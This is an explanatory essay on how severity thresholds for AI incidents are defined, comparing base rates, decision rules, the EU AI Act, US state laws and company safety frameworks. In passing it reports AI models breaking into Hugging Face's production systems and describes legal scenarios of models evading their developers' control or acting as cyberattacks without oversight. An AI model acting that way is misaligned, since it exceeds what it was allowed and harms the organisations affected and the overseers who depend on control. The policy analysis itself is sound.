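# Setting severity thresholds for AI incidents against the base rate of ordinary harm

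## What a severity threshold is for

A severity threshold is the level of harm at which a duty begins. A company that builds or runs an AI system can handle an event below the threshold as it sees fit, but above it the company must take a specific action, such as reporting the event to a regulator, escalating it to people with more authority, or stopping the system. Aviation, medicine and nuclear power have long used such thresholds. Thresholds for AI are recent, and there is little agreement about where to set them.

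Two cases that became public in mid-2026 show the difficulty. In June, Kristie Carrier sued OpenAI over the death of her daughter Alice, who died by suicide in 2025 at the age of 24 (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026). The lawsuit alleges that Alice told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts more than a dozen times and that OpenAI's safety systems never flagged the conversations for human review. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said that the version of ChatGPT Alice used is no longer available. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). The break-in injured nobody, but OpenAI (2026) called it "an unprecedented cyber incident".

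The death is far more severe than the break-in if we judge by harm done, but there is a strong case for calling the break-in severe because of what it revealed about harm that could come later. Much of the disagreement over AI thresholds comes from people using a definition built for judging harm done to judge what an event reveals about future harm, or the reverse.

### Incidents, hazards and risk

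The most widely discussed definitions come from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies. Its paper *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harm may be to health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to human rights and certain other legal protections, or to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to" an incident.

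The wording comes from *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), which also describes two higher tiers. A serious AI incident leads to "the death of a person", serious harm to health or property, or comparably serious damage to infrastructure or rights. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or a society and may exceed its capacity to cope.

Under these definitions, Alice Carrier's death is a serious AI incident if the chatbot contributed to it, which the lawsuit has to establish. The Hugging Face break-in is probably an incident, because Perset and Aranda count financial and reputational damage to organisations as harm to property. It is a serious incident if the damage amounts to "serious harm to property", but they leave each jurisdiction to decide what "serious" means. It could also be a serious AI hazard if the same behaviour could plausibly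 have led to something much worse.

A near miss is an event that caused little or no harm but could plausibly have caused much more. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), which reviews reporting in nine safety-critical American industries, classifies them as incidents. This choice can greatly change an incident count. According to one healthcare estimate that Wei and Heim cite, near misses happen up to 300 times as often as events that do harm.

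"Hazard" also has an older meaning. OPSS, the UK's product safety regulator, defines it as "a potential source of harm", and Electropedia's *hazard* (2013), an entry in an international vocabulary of electrical engineering, uses nearly the same words. A frayed cable is a hazard in this sense even when nobody touches it. An engineer's list of hazards and a database of "AI hazards" may therefore share few entries.

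Severity is how bad an event's consequences are, regardless of how likely the event was. Risk combines severity with probability, and *Article 3* of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, defines it that way. Perset and Aranda give the example of a chemical plant, where the risk from an explosion is greater if many people live nearby. The simplest way to calculate risk is to multiply probability by severity. A 1-in-100 chance of 10 deaths and a 1-in-10,000 chance of 1,000 deaths both come to 0.1 expected deaths, so the risk is equal. A severity threshold of 50 deaths ignores probability, so only the second event would meet it.

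### Before the event and after it

Companies and regulators use severity thresholds at two points. Before anything has gone wrong, a developer uses one to decide which possible outcomes its safeguards must prevent. It imagines a scenario, such as a model helping someone make a pathogen, estimates how much harm would follow, and compares the estimate with the threshold. After something has gone wrong, the developer or a regulator uses a threshold to decide whether the event calls for a report or escalation.

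People know very different things when planning for an incident and after one has happened. A planner chooses the cause of a scenario but has to guess how much harm it would do. After a death, the harm is certain, but the cause may be in dispute for years. After a break-in or a theft, the cause may be clear within days while the harm continues somewhere the developer cannot see.

A threshold that works for planning can fail as a trigger for reporting. SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most advanced models, uses a figure of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured. That figure is workable for planning because it directs effort towards scenarios of mass harm. It would be a poor trigger for a report, since the regulator would learn of a dangerous system only after the mass harm had happened. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) gives the example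 of a breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm, yet stays below the law's numerical thresholds.

A threshold of one death has the opposite weakness. It works reasonably well for triggering reports, because a death is easy to recognise even when its cause is not. But it works badly for planning when a general-purpose chatbot has hundreds of millions of users, because almost any design decision could contribute to a death somewhere. Every scenario then falls within scope, so the threshold doesn't help anyone choose between them.

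Gomez and colleagues ran ten AI incidents through an eight-step escalation scheme they had designed, to find where it failed. One weakness they identify in existing laws is that they require confirmed harm. A developer may discover that someone has stolen a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) but be unable to learn what the thief does next. Gomez and colleagues would escalate before any harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and its results. This gap in the laws follows from their wording, but ten cases scored by the scheme's designers are thin evidence of how often it matters.

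### Harm that would have happened anyway

People who use AI systems fall ill, have accidents, lose money to fraud and die for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. The more users a system has, the more of these events will happen to them.

Suppose that ten million people use an AI service for a year. Suppose also that a certain kind of hospital admission happens to 5 in every 100,000 people a year without the service. That frequency is the base rate: how often the harm occurs in the absence of the cause under study. The exposure is the amount of activity in which harm could occur, here ten million people for one year. Base rate multiplied by exposure gives the expected count, the number of admissions that would have happened anyway:

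5/100,000 × 10,000,000 = 500

If hospitals record 600 admissions among the users, the excess (the observed count minus the expected count) is 100.

If a law required a report for every such admission, regulators would receive 600 reports, about 100 of which would concern harm that the service added. They could not tell from the reports which 100 these were, and a report picked at random would have about a 17% chance (100/600) of being one of them. If the service doubled its users, the count expected from the base rate alone would rise from 500 to 1,000, even though the service was no more dangerous. A threshold set as a fixed count of events will therefore be crossed more and more often as AI spreads.

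The expected count of 500 assumes that users resemble the general population, so it is wrong if they are younger, lonelier or sicker. The total also varies by chance, so a small excess means little without a statistical test. And because the excess is a net figure, it can hide harm. If a service prevented 200 admissions and caused 100, the total would be 400, which is better than expected even though the service harmed people.

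The base rate also explains part of the contrast between the death and the break-in. Suicide is common enough that some of ChatGPT's users would die by it in any year, whatever the chatbot did. This has no bearing on whether the chatbot contributed to a particular death, but it means that a count of deaths among users carries little information by itself. AI models breaking into another company's production systems on their own had hardly any base rate in July 2026, so even one such event was almost entirely in excess of the expected count. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called it "possibly the first of its kind" in a statement that OpenAI published.

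### False alarms and misses

Any threshold can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm is an event that triggers the duty but is not the kind the threshold is meant to catch, like the 500 admissions above. A miss is an event that the threshold is meant to catch but that does not trigger the duty.

False alarms take up staff time, and too many of them make staff less attentive. Wei and Heim say a threshold should catch all or most of the new hazards that people could learn from, without being so low that reports overwhelm the system. A hospital study they cite shows how hard it is to do both. Fewer than 1% of the safety incidents that staff reported had caused major harm, and 82% had caused none. A threshold set at major harm would exclude more than 99% of the reports, including most of the near misses, while accepting every report would leave more than 100 times as many to handle. Gomez and colleagues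 describe the extreme case, a harm so continuous and widespread that it always meets the criteria. Escalating it permanently makes escalation meaningless, but never escalating it leaves the harm invisible. They propose that regulators watch for an abnormal change in its rate, severity or distribution.

A miss matters mostly because of the harm that a timely response would have prevented, which is difficult to measure. Wei and Heim cite some evidence from data breaches, a 2023 study by Kesari of laws that require companies to report breaches to a state's attorney general. Kesari found that these laws cut consumers' identity-theft complaints by an average of 10.1%. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report them even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.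 It is less clear why the laws worked. They may have deterred careless practices more than they sped up responses.

A simple rule from decision theory balances the two errors. Let *p* be the probability that the event is of the kind sought, given what is known so far. Let *M* be the cost of a miss and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Doing nothing has an expected cost of *p* × *M*, and acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*. It makes sense to act when

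*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

which is the same as acting when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). The rule compares errors only, so *M* has to be net of whatever the duty costs when it is justified.

With invented but not absurd figures, three duties might look like this:

| Duty | Cost if needless (*F*) | Cost if wrongly omitted (*M*) | Act when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short report | $2,000 | $98,000 | 2% |
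| Outside investigation | $200,000 | $1.8 million | 10% |
| Halting the model | $50 million | $50 million | 50% |

Omitting a report does less harm than omitting a halt, since a report prevents less by itself. But a report is worth making at a far lower probability, because a needless one imposes so little burden. At the 17% probability in the hospital example, the rule favours reporting and investigating but not halting the model. A light duty can therefore have a lower severity threshold than a burdensome one. Lowering the threshold lets in more ordinary events, which lowers *p* among the events that cross it, but a short report remains worthwhile when *p* is low.

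The value of *p* also changes as evidence comes in. The 17% applies to an admission about which nothing else is known, and the logs of a user's conversations could lower *p* to near zero or raise it well above 50%. For high-severity incidents, Wei and Heim suggest requiring the company to file a quick first report and amend it as it investigates. The first report helps to determine whether the more demanding duties apply.

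For some events, the calculation is hardly necessary. Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, which Gomez and colleagues take as a model, a country must notify the WHO of even a single case of smallpox. Smallpox no longer circulates, so the expected count is zero. Once a laboratory has confirmed the case, *p* is nearly 1, and the burden of notifying is small compared with the harm of an epidemic.

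Sending a report has little downside only while it is safe for the sender. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the American aviation regulator, has collected more than two million reports since 1975. NASA removes the reporters' identities, and with some exceptions the regulator cannot use the reports for enforcement. If each report exposed its sender to a fine, *F* would include the fine, and people would wait until they were much surer before reporting anything.

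The rule also doesn't specify whose losses to count. A company bears most of the loss from a needless halt, in revenue, while users and strangers bear much of the harm from a miss. A company that counts only its own losses will understate *M* and set the bar for action too high. Gomez and colleagues find a similar imbalance in information. Developers see most of the early signs of trouble but have the least institutional incentive to report them. They argue that reports should therefore be mandatory, which seems sound for short reports. The argument is weaker for halts, because a regulator that does not bear *F* could err just as badly by setting the bar too low.

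## How AI laws and company frameworks define severe and catastrophic harm

Legislators and companies have set very different severity thresholds for AI. Under the EU's AI Act, one death is enough for a "serious incident". "Catastrophic" begins at 51 people killed or seriously injured in California law, and at a million deaths in a 2026 survey of experts. Some of this variation makes sense, because a short report and a halt to development call for different thresholds. But few of the documents give reasons for their numbers.

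### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, applies to developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The central term is "catastrophic risk". In the text of the act, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, this is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will "materially contribute" to either of two outcomes:

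- the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property

The outcome has to arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
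- evades the control of its developer or user

The list of three is a causal condition, so harm from any other cause does not count, however large it is. Suppose a hospital uses a frontier model to read scans, the model keeps missing a common cancer, and 200 patients die. That is four times the number of deaths in the act, but a misread scan is not on the list, so the act does not class the risk of such an error as catastrophic.

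The act also excludes three kinds of risk. The first is risk from information that the public can already get in much the same form, such as from a textbook, without using any foundation model (the broad class of general-purpose models that includes frontier models). The second is risk from lawful activity of the federal government. The third is risk from harm that a model caused in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

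Deaths and serious injuries appear to count together under the act, so 11 deaths and 40 serious injuries would be enough to meet the threshold. The act does not combine casualties with property damage, so an incident with 45 deaths and $900 million in damage falls below both thresholds. Property includes intangible property, so some losses from hacking count. The act does not define "serious injury" or specify the probability at which a risk becomes "material".

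These figures apply mostly to planning. A large developer must publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, and must summarise its assessments when it releases a new model. Developers must also report any "critical safety incident", a separate term covering catastrophic harm that has happened and some events with far less harm. They have 15 days to do so, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

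California's legislature gave no reason for choosing 50 people or $1 billion. The act's sixteen opening findings mention AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, but not these figures. The act also sets no schedule for reviewing them. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but this duty doesn't cover "catastrophic risk", the definition that contains the figures.

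New York initially set a higher threshold in the version of its RAISE Act that the governor signed in late 2025. That version used the term "critical harm", which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes as at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or damage of $1 billion or more. According to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*, the harm also had to come from specific scenarios, such as the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

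The number changed because of a political bargain between Governor Kathy Hochul and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores. Hochul had reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). They settled on a text that borrows much of California's wording and keeps several provisions of the original. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) reports that Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and that it takes effect on January 1, 2027. It uses California's thresholds of more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The change adds incidents with 51 to 99 casualties and little property damage, which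 include many plausible attacks.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. It also takes effect on January 1, 2027, though Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that many of its duties begin only in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls its definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to those of California and New York. A shared definition simplifies compliance, but it is weak evidence that 50 is the right number, because New York took the figure from California and Illinois then enacted nearly the same text.

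### The EU's serious incident

The AI Act takes almost the opposite approach. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of four results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
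- serious harm to property or the environment

The EU article sets no minimum number of victims, so one death is enough. It also doesn't list dangerous behaviours. The 200 missed cancers in the hospital example would not count in California, but a single death resulting from them could be a serious incident in the EU.

The results other than death are hard to apply. Gomez and colleagues point out that "serious harm to a person's health" assumes a measurable level of seriousness, which developers do not have. The clause on fundamental rights is even harder to apply. Before a developer can use it as a trigger, somebody has to map every relevant obligation, decide what would breach each one, and work out how a breach would show up in the developer's data. Gomez and colleagues prefer the EU's rules for financial firms, which combine several lower thresholds, to both this vague wording and California's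 high figures.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. As published in July 2025, the Code sets a different deadline for a first report on each kind of incident: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. These deadlines fit urgency better than severity, since a death is surely worse than many breaches but has a longer deadline. A failing power grid or a stolen model can do more harm within days, and a quick report may help prevent it.

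### What companies count as severe

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains how the company prepares for dangerous capabilities in its models. It defines "severe harm" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

OpenAI's definition of severe harm determines which dangers the company plans for, but its duties depend on what a model can do, so it does not have to wait for thousands of deaths before acting. OpenAI first asks whether a capability could plausibly lead to severe harm. It then asks whether it can measure the capability, whether the threat model is severe enough, whether the outcome is "net new" (impossible at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021), and whether the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI credits Meta's safety framework as a partial source for these criteria. It sets thresholds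 for capabilities that meet them. For example, a model that gives novices meaningful help in making known biological weapons needs strong safeguards before release. If a model would let an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

OpenAI says it sets the bar high so that the most severe risks receive attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many smaller harms. This is a sensible argument against a threshold that almost any scenario would meet, but it doesn't justify a specific number, because it would support a threshold of hundreds of deaths as well as it would one of tens of thousands.

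OpenAI has since adopted a second definition. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the company's legal duties in California and the EU, says severe harm includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of property damage or loss, from a single incident. If "thousands" of deaths means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" of dollars means at least $200 billion, the Preparedness Framework's thresholds are at least 40 times higher for deaths and 200 times higher for financial losses. OpenAI acknowledges that the definitions may differ, and presents the governance framework as a baseline for compliance and the Preparedness Framework as its own approach to the most serious risks.

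The governance framework also differs slightly from California's wording, since its figure covers only "fatalities". An incident with 20 deaths and 100 serious injuries would exceed the act's threshold but not OpenAI's. This probably makes no legal difference, because OpenAI states elsewhere in the document that it covers catastrophic risks as the act defines them. OpenAI uses neither document to grade incidents that have already happened. It determines their severity under a separate incident response plan and then checks whether the law requires a report.

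Anthropic does not set a numerical threshold for catastrophic risk. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, 2026, uses the term in its "plain meaning", for the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic says it wants to keep the policy focused on the risks it prioritises most, and it handles statutory definitions such as California's in separate compliance documents. The policy gives a benchmark only for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, where catastrophic potential means consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19, which killed millions of people. Google DeepMind takes another approach and excludes harm that happens regularly.

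Relying on the ordinary meaning of words like "catastrophic" has some advantages over setting a numerical threshold. Estimates of how many people a hypothetical attack would kill can easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so with a precise threshold, people may just argue about the estimate instead. A death count is also a poor measure of a collapse in government. But without a stated threshold, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has kept to its standard or quietly relaxed it.

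*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that vagueness of this kind was normal. It scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, for an earlier version of its policy. The scores involve judgement and measure what companies have written rather than what they do. Still, they suggest that a figure for harm is only part of what is missing. Stelling and colleagues also want companies to state a probability, which neither of OpenAI's definitions includes.

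### Scales with several levels

A graded scale can attach a different duty to each level of harm. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes bands such as 0–10 deaths and 11–100 deaths, on a scale that could run to 10 million.

Early scales for AI defined severity in words rather than numbers. One scale that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of incident reports, has used defines harm as "critical" if many people died or nearly died, or if serious disruption occurred or nearly occurred on a national or global scale. Careful readers could disagree about how many people count as "many", and the definition puts events that killed many people in the same class as events that nearly did.

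MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rates the incidents in the same database on five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, in each of 13 categories of harm. It adds measurable criteria to a taxonomy from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), an American research centre. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* notes that data on tangible harm, such as injuries and property damage, are more consistent and less noisy than data on intangible harm, such as violations of rights.

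A language model assigns the tracker's ratings. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes an early version. Spot checks of that version suggested that about 20% of incidents had a rating one or two levels away from a human's. MIT now reports that the tool agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used a closely related scale to survey 272 experts. This was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing one another's reasons. The researchers chose the scale because it was the best available one they could find. MIT FutureTech, a research group, has published the full definitions, which cover ten categories. The levels for physical harm and for money are:

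| Level | Physical harm | Property damage or financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more |

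In the money column, level 4 ends at $10 billion and level 5 begins at $100 billion, so a loss of $50 billion has no level. Most levels in that column also span a factor of 100, so a rating that is off by one level can misstate a loss a hundredfold.

When an incident causes several kinds of harm, the survey uses the highest level reached in any category. This ignores how many categories were affected, a problem Gomez and colleagues also encountered when they scored two of their test cases, one about sexual deepfakes and one about psychological harm from chatbots. Both cases reached level 3 in several categories and level 4 in none, although regulators had clearly treated the harm as severe.

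Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, offer a scale of six "Harm Severity Levels". Their paper adapts a method that nuclear and aerospace engineers use to estimate the probability and size of accidents. Each level starts at the figure shown:

| Level | Deaths | Damage | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | A bad multi-car crash |
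| 2 Tragic | 20 | $200 million | A plane crash |
| 3 Severe | 700 | $7 billion | Hurricane Katrina |
| 4 Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion | The Iraq War |
| 5 Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | The Second World War |
| 6 Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | A third world war |

The death figures come from a formula based on the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. To find the upper end of level *n*, multiply together *n* consecutive Fibonacci numbers, beginning with the eighth, which is 21, and round the result:

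- Level 1: 21, or about 20
- Level 2: 21 × 34 = 714, or about 700
- Level 3: 714 × 55 = 39,270, or about 40,000
- Level 4: 39,270 × 89 = 3,495,030, or about 3.5 million
- Level 5: 3,495,030 × 144 = 503,284,320, or about 500 million

The formula gives the upper end of each level, which is also where the next level starts, so it reproduces the column of deaths. For level 6, the upper end is about 117 billion deaths, about fourteen times the number of people alive, so the top level has no practical upper limit.

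Most of the examples fit their levels. The September 11 attacks, another example for level 3, killed about 3,000 people, and the Second World War killed tens of millions. The level 5 example of a pandemic "worse than Covid-19" is slightly off, because COVID-19's official toll of about 7 million is already at level 5.

The money column is less reliable. At levels 1, 2, 3 and 5, the damage figure is $10 million for every death. The same rate would give $400 billion at level 4, so the printed $40 billion is probably missing a zero. The paper's placement of Hurricane Katrina at level 3 supports this reading, because the storm's roughly $125 billion of damage would reach level 4 under the printed figure but not under the corrected one. The unemployment row has a similar error, with 12 million people out of work for at least a year at level 4 but only 15,000 at level 5.

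Wisakanto and colleagues justify the accelerating steps by arguing that AI's effects can cascade through society. They also write that they picked the starting point and range to match meaningful and practical scales, so the formula is not independent evidence for the numbers it produces. The steps grow from a factor of 34 to a factor of 144, which makes the scale coarser as the harm gets worse. Level 5, for example, covers 3.5 million to 500 million deaths.

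### One event under every definition

Imagine an event involving a frontier model that kills 60 people and does $2 billion in damage. The definitions sort it like this:

| Definition | People | Money | Condition on cause | The event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | One death, or serious harm to health | "Serious harm" to property | AI led to it, directly or indirectly | Serious incident |
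| California, New York and Illinois, "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Single incident, listed causes | Above both figures, but counts only with a listed cause |
| New York's earlier text, "critical harm" | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | Listed scenarios | Above the money figure only |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, "severe harm" | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion | Single incident, model contributed materially | Above both figures |
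| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, "severe harm" | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | New risk from a frontier capability | Far below both figures |
| Anthropic's policy, "catastrophic risk" | No figure | No figure | Advanced AI | Below, on any natural reading |
| Delphi study, five levels | Level 3 | Level 4 | Risks from AI | Level 4, "severe" |
| Harm Severity Levels, six levels | Level 2 | Level 2 | Risks from AI | Level 2, "tragic" |

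The state laws define a risk rather than an event, so the question under them is whether a developer should have planned for such an event. That depends on how the harm came about. Suppose 60 people die in a winter blackout. California's law covers this kind of event if an AI agent caused the blackout by attacking the grid without human oversight. Its definition does not apply if the blackout happened because a utility relied on a model's mistaken forecast of demand, even though the deaths and damage are the same. The EU's definition could cover both cases.

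The event also shows how differently the scales weigh lives against money. Dividing a threshold's dollar figure by its number of casualties gives the loss that counts as much as one casualty. In California, it is $20 million per person killed or seriously injured ($1 billion / 50). For most of the Harm Severity Levels, it is $10 million per death, and Wisakanto and colleagues intend the two columns to be equivalent. In the Delphi study, it is about $1 million per death at the start of level 4 and only $100,000 at the start of level 5, so an incident can reach the top of that scale far more easily through financial loss than through deaths. The imaginary event reaches level 4 because of its financial loss, since its 60 deaths alone would have left it at level 3.

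Mylius, whose severity scale the Delphi researchers drew on, did not claim that its levels were equivalent across categories. Taking the highest level from any category treats them as equivalent. Saeri and colleagues recognise this problem and note that experts may have concentrated on financial harm because it was easier to quantify. On average, the experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030, but some of that probability may come from outcomes that cause $100 billion in losses but few deaths. Saeri and colleagues compare their figures with those from forecasting tournaments. One tournament set the threshold for catastrophe at 800 million deaths, and its estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. The tournaments used different forecasters and questions, but much of the gap probably comes from the different definitions of catastrophe.

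## Defining severe harm as harm that does not happen regularly

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most mental work at least as well as skilled people. Under its definition, an incident causes severe harm if it is "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". The paper leaves the exact threshold open and describes only the two ends of the range. Existential risks, which would permanently destroy humanity, are clearly severe. At the other end, "any harm that happens regularly is not a severe harm". A self-driving car crash doesn't count, because human drivers regularly have fatal crashes.

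The definition is meant to separate harms that call for different methods. For most risks, Shah and colleagues favour a strategy they call "observe and mitigate". A developer releases a technology in progressively wider stages and looks for problems through monitoring, incident reports and rewards for people who find faults. Once it knows what goes wrong in practice, it adds stricter measures aimed at those problems. Restrictions imposed too early, based on guesswork, may remove benefits without removing much harm. Shah and colleagues cite airline deregulation, which brought large economic benefits and did not make flying less safe.

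Waiting to observe a harm before acting on it makes no sense if the harm is too great to allow even once. During the Manhattan Project, scientists worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere. They couldn't find out by trying, so they had to rule it out by theoretical analysis. Shah and colleagues want developers to treat severe harm from AI with the same kind of precaution.

They don't present this as a formal argument, but it depends on something like these three steps:

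1. Society has learned to manage harms that recur.
2. Society can manage a harm of the same kind and size in the same way when AI causes it.
3. Developers should therefore keep precaution for the remaining harms.

### Learning from harm that recurs

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) argued that people developed their attitudes to familiar dangers such as car accidents, poisonous foods and epidemics by trial and error, because these disasters had happened many times. He argued that this approach can't work for existential risks because they leave no opportunity to learn from a mistake.

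But Bostrom's list of familiar dangers also includes the two world wars, the Black Death and the Chernobyl nuclear accident. Recurrence alone doesn't make a harm manageable. Trial and error works when a harm happens often enough to provide data, when each instance is small enough to recover from, and when people can work out what caused it. Car crashes meet these conditions. Influenza pandemics also recur, with new ones beginning in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, but people learn slowly from four events in a century, and the first killed tens of millions. Shah and colleagues don't say how often a harm must happen to count as regular. If a pandemic every few decades were enough, their definition of severe harm would exclude a pandemic that someone started with the help of AI, which they surely don't intend.

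Road deaths are a harder case because they meet all the conditions for learning, yet still number more than a million a year worldwide. An AI product that raised the total by 5% would cause more than 50,000 extra deaths a year without any single crash counting as severe. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in risk in absolute terms because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

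The best reply is that the definition sorts harms by the method needed to address them, not by importance. Governments count road deaths and have reduced them with seat belts, drink-driving laws and safer roads. They have a decent chance of noticing an extra 50,000 deaths and doing something about them. Shah and colleagues also say the risks outside their paper's scope are important.

This reply succeeds, but it makes "severe" a misleading name for the category. Like California's figure, the definition also suits planning better than reporting. A regulator who used it to decide which events companies must report would receive no reports about the extra road deaths, even though "observe and mitigate" requires someone to track such harms.

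### When AI causes the same harm

A self-driving car that kills a pedestrian does the same harm as a human driver who kills one. But a fleet of self-driving cars may differ from a population of human drivers, because the cars might all run the same software.

Suppose that two fleets each kill one person a day on average. In one fleet, the crashes are independent of each other, as human drivers' crashes mostly are. In the other, all the deaths come from faulty software updates, which happen about once in 1,000 days, or every three years, and kill 1,000 people in a single day. Over a long enough period, the two fleets' measured crash rates would be the same. But the fleet with independent crashes would have a day with ten or more deaths only about once in 25,000 years (using the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of independent events).

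Individual computers crash regularly, but millions rarely crash at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of at least $2 billion in losses in the UK alone. It also lists a greater tendency to fail together, along with greater speed and scale, among the ways in which AI systems differ from human employees.

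Shah and colleagues have a good answer, because their definition applies to incidents. A thousand crashes caused by one update are a single incident, and incidents of that size do not happen regularly. With this answer, a developer has to ask which failures could share a cause before deciding that a harm is ordinary. A regulator who looks at crash reports one by one could also miss a severe incident until somebody connects the reports.

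Whether a harm happens regularly also depends on the population. Industrial explosions that kill dozens of people recur worldwide, but a town that loses a tenth of its residents in one has no experience of coping with such a loss. The definition is still defensible if the town can rebuild with help from engineers, doctors and insurers elsewhere who have that experience. This defence fails for what Bostrom calls a "terminal" local risk, which destroys a group or cripples it irreversibly. His example is genocide, which has happened many times without anyone learning how to manage it. The OECD's definition of an AI disaster handles local harm better because it refers to a community's capacity to cope as well as a whole society's.

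### Which harms are left for precaution

Shah and colleagues count an incident as severe only if it harms humanity significantly and the harm does not happen regularly. A rare event can therefore fall short of severe harm. If an AI agent misreads a shopping list and orders 4,000 eggs for a small office, the event may be unprecedented, but nobody needs to halt a model over it.

A bigger problem is that the definition doesn't settle whether the harms in between are severe. In the earlier example, an AI agent attacks a power grid and causes a blackout in which 60 people die. Such an attack is not regular, and it does not significantly harm humanity in any obvious sense. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's working policy on dangerous capabilities, now has a lower tier for models that could cause "significant but not severe" harm. The tier covers chemical, biological,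 radiological and nuclear weapons, and some risks from misaligned models (models that act against their developers' intentions), but it does not yet cover people using models for cyberattacks. The tier is a sensible addition, but the framework gives no figure for where "significant" ends and "severe" begins.

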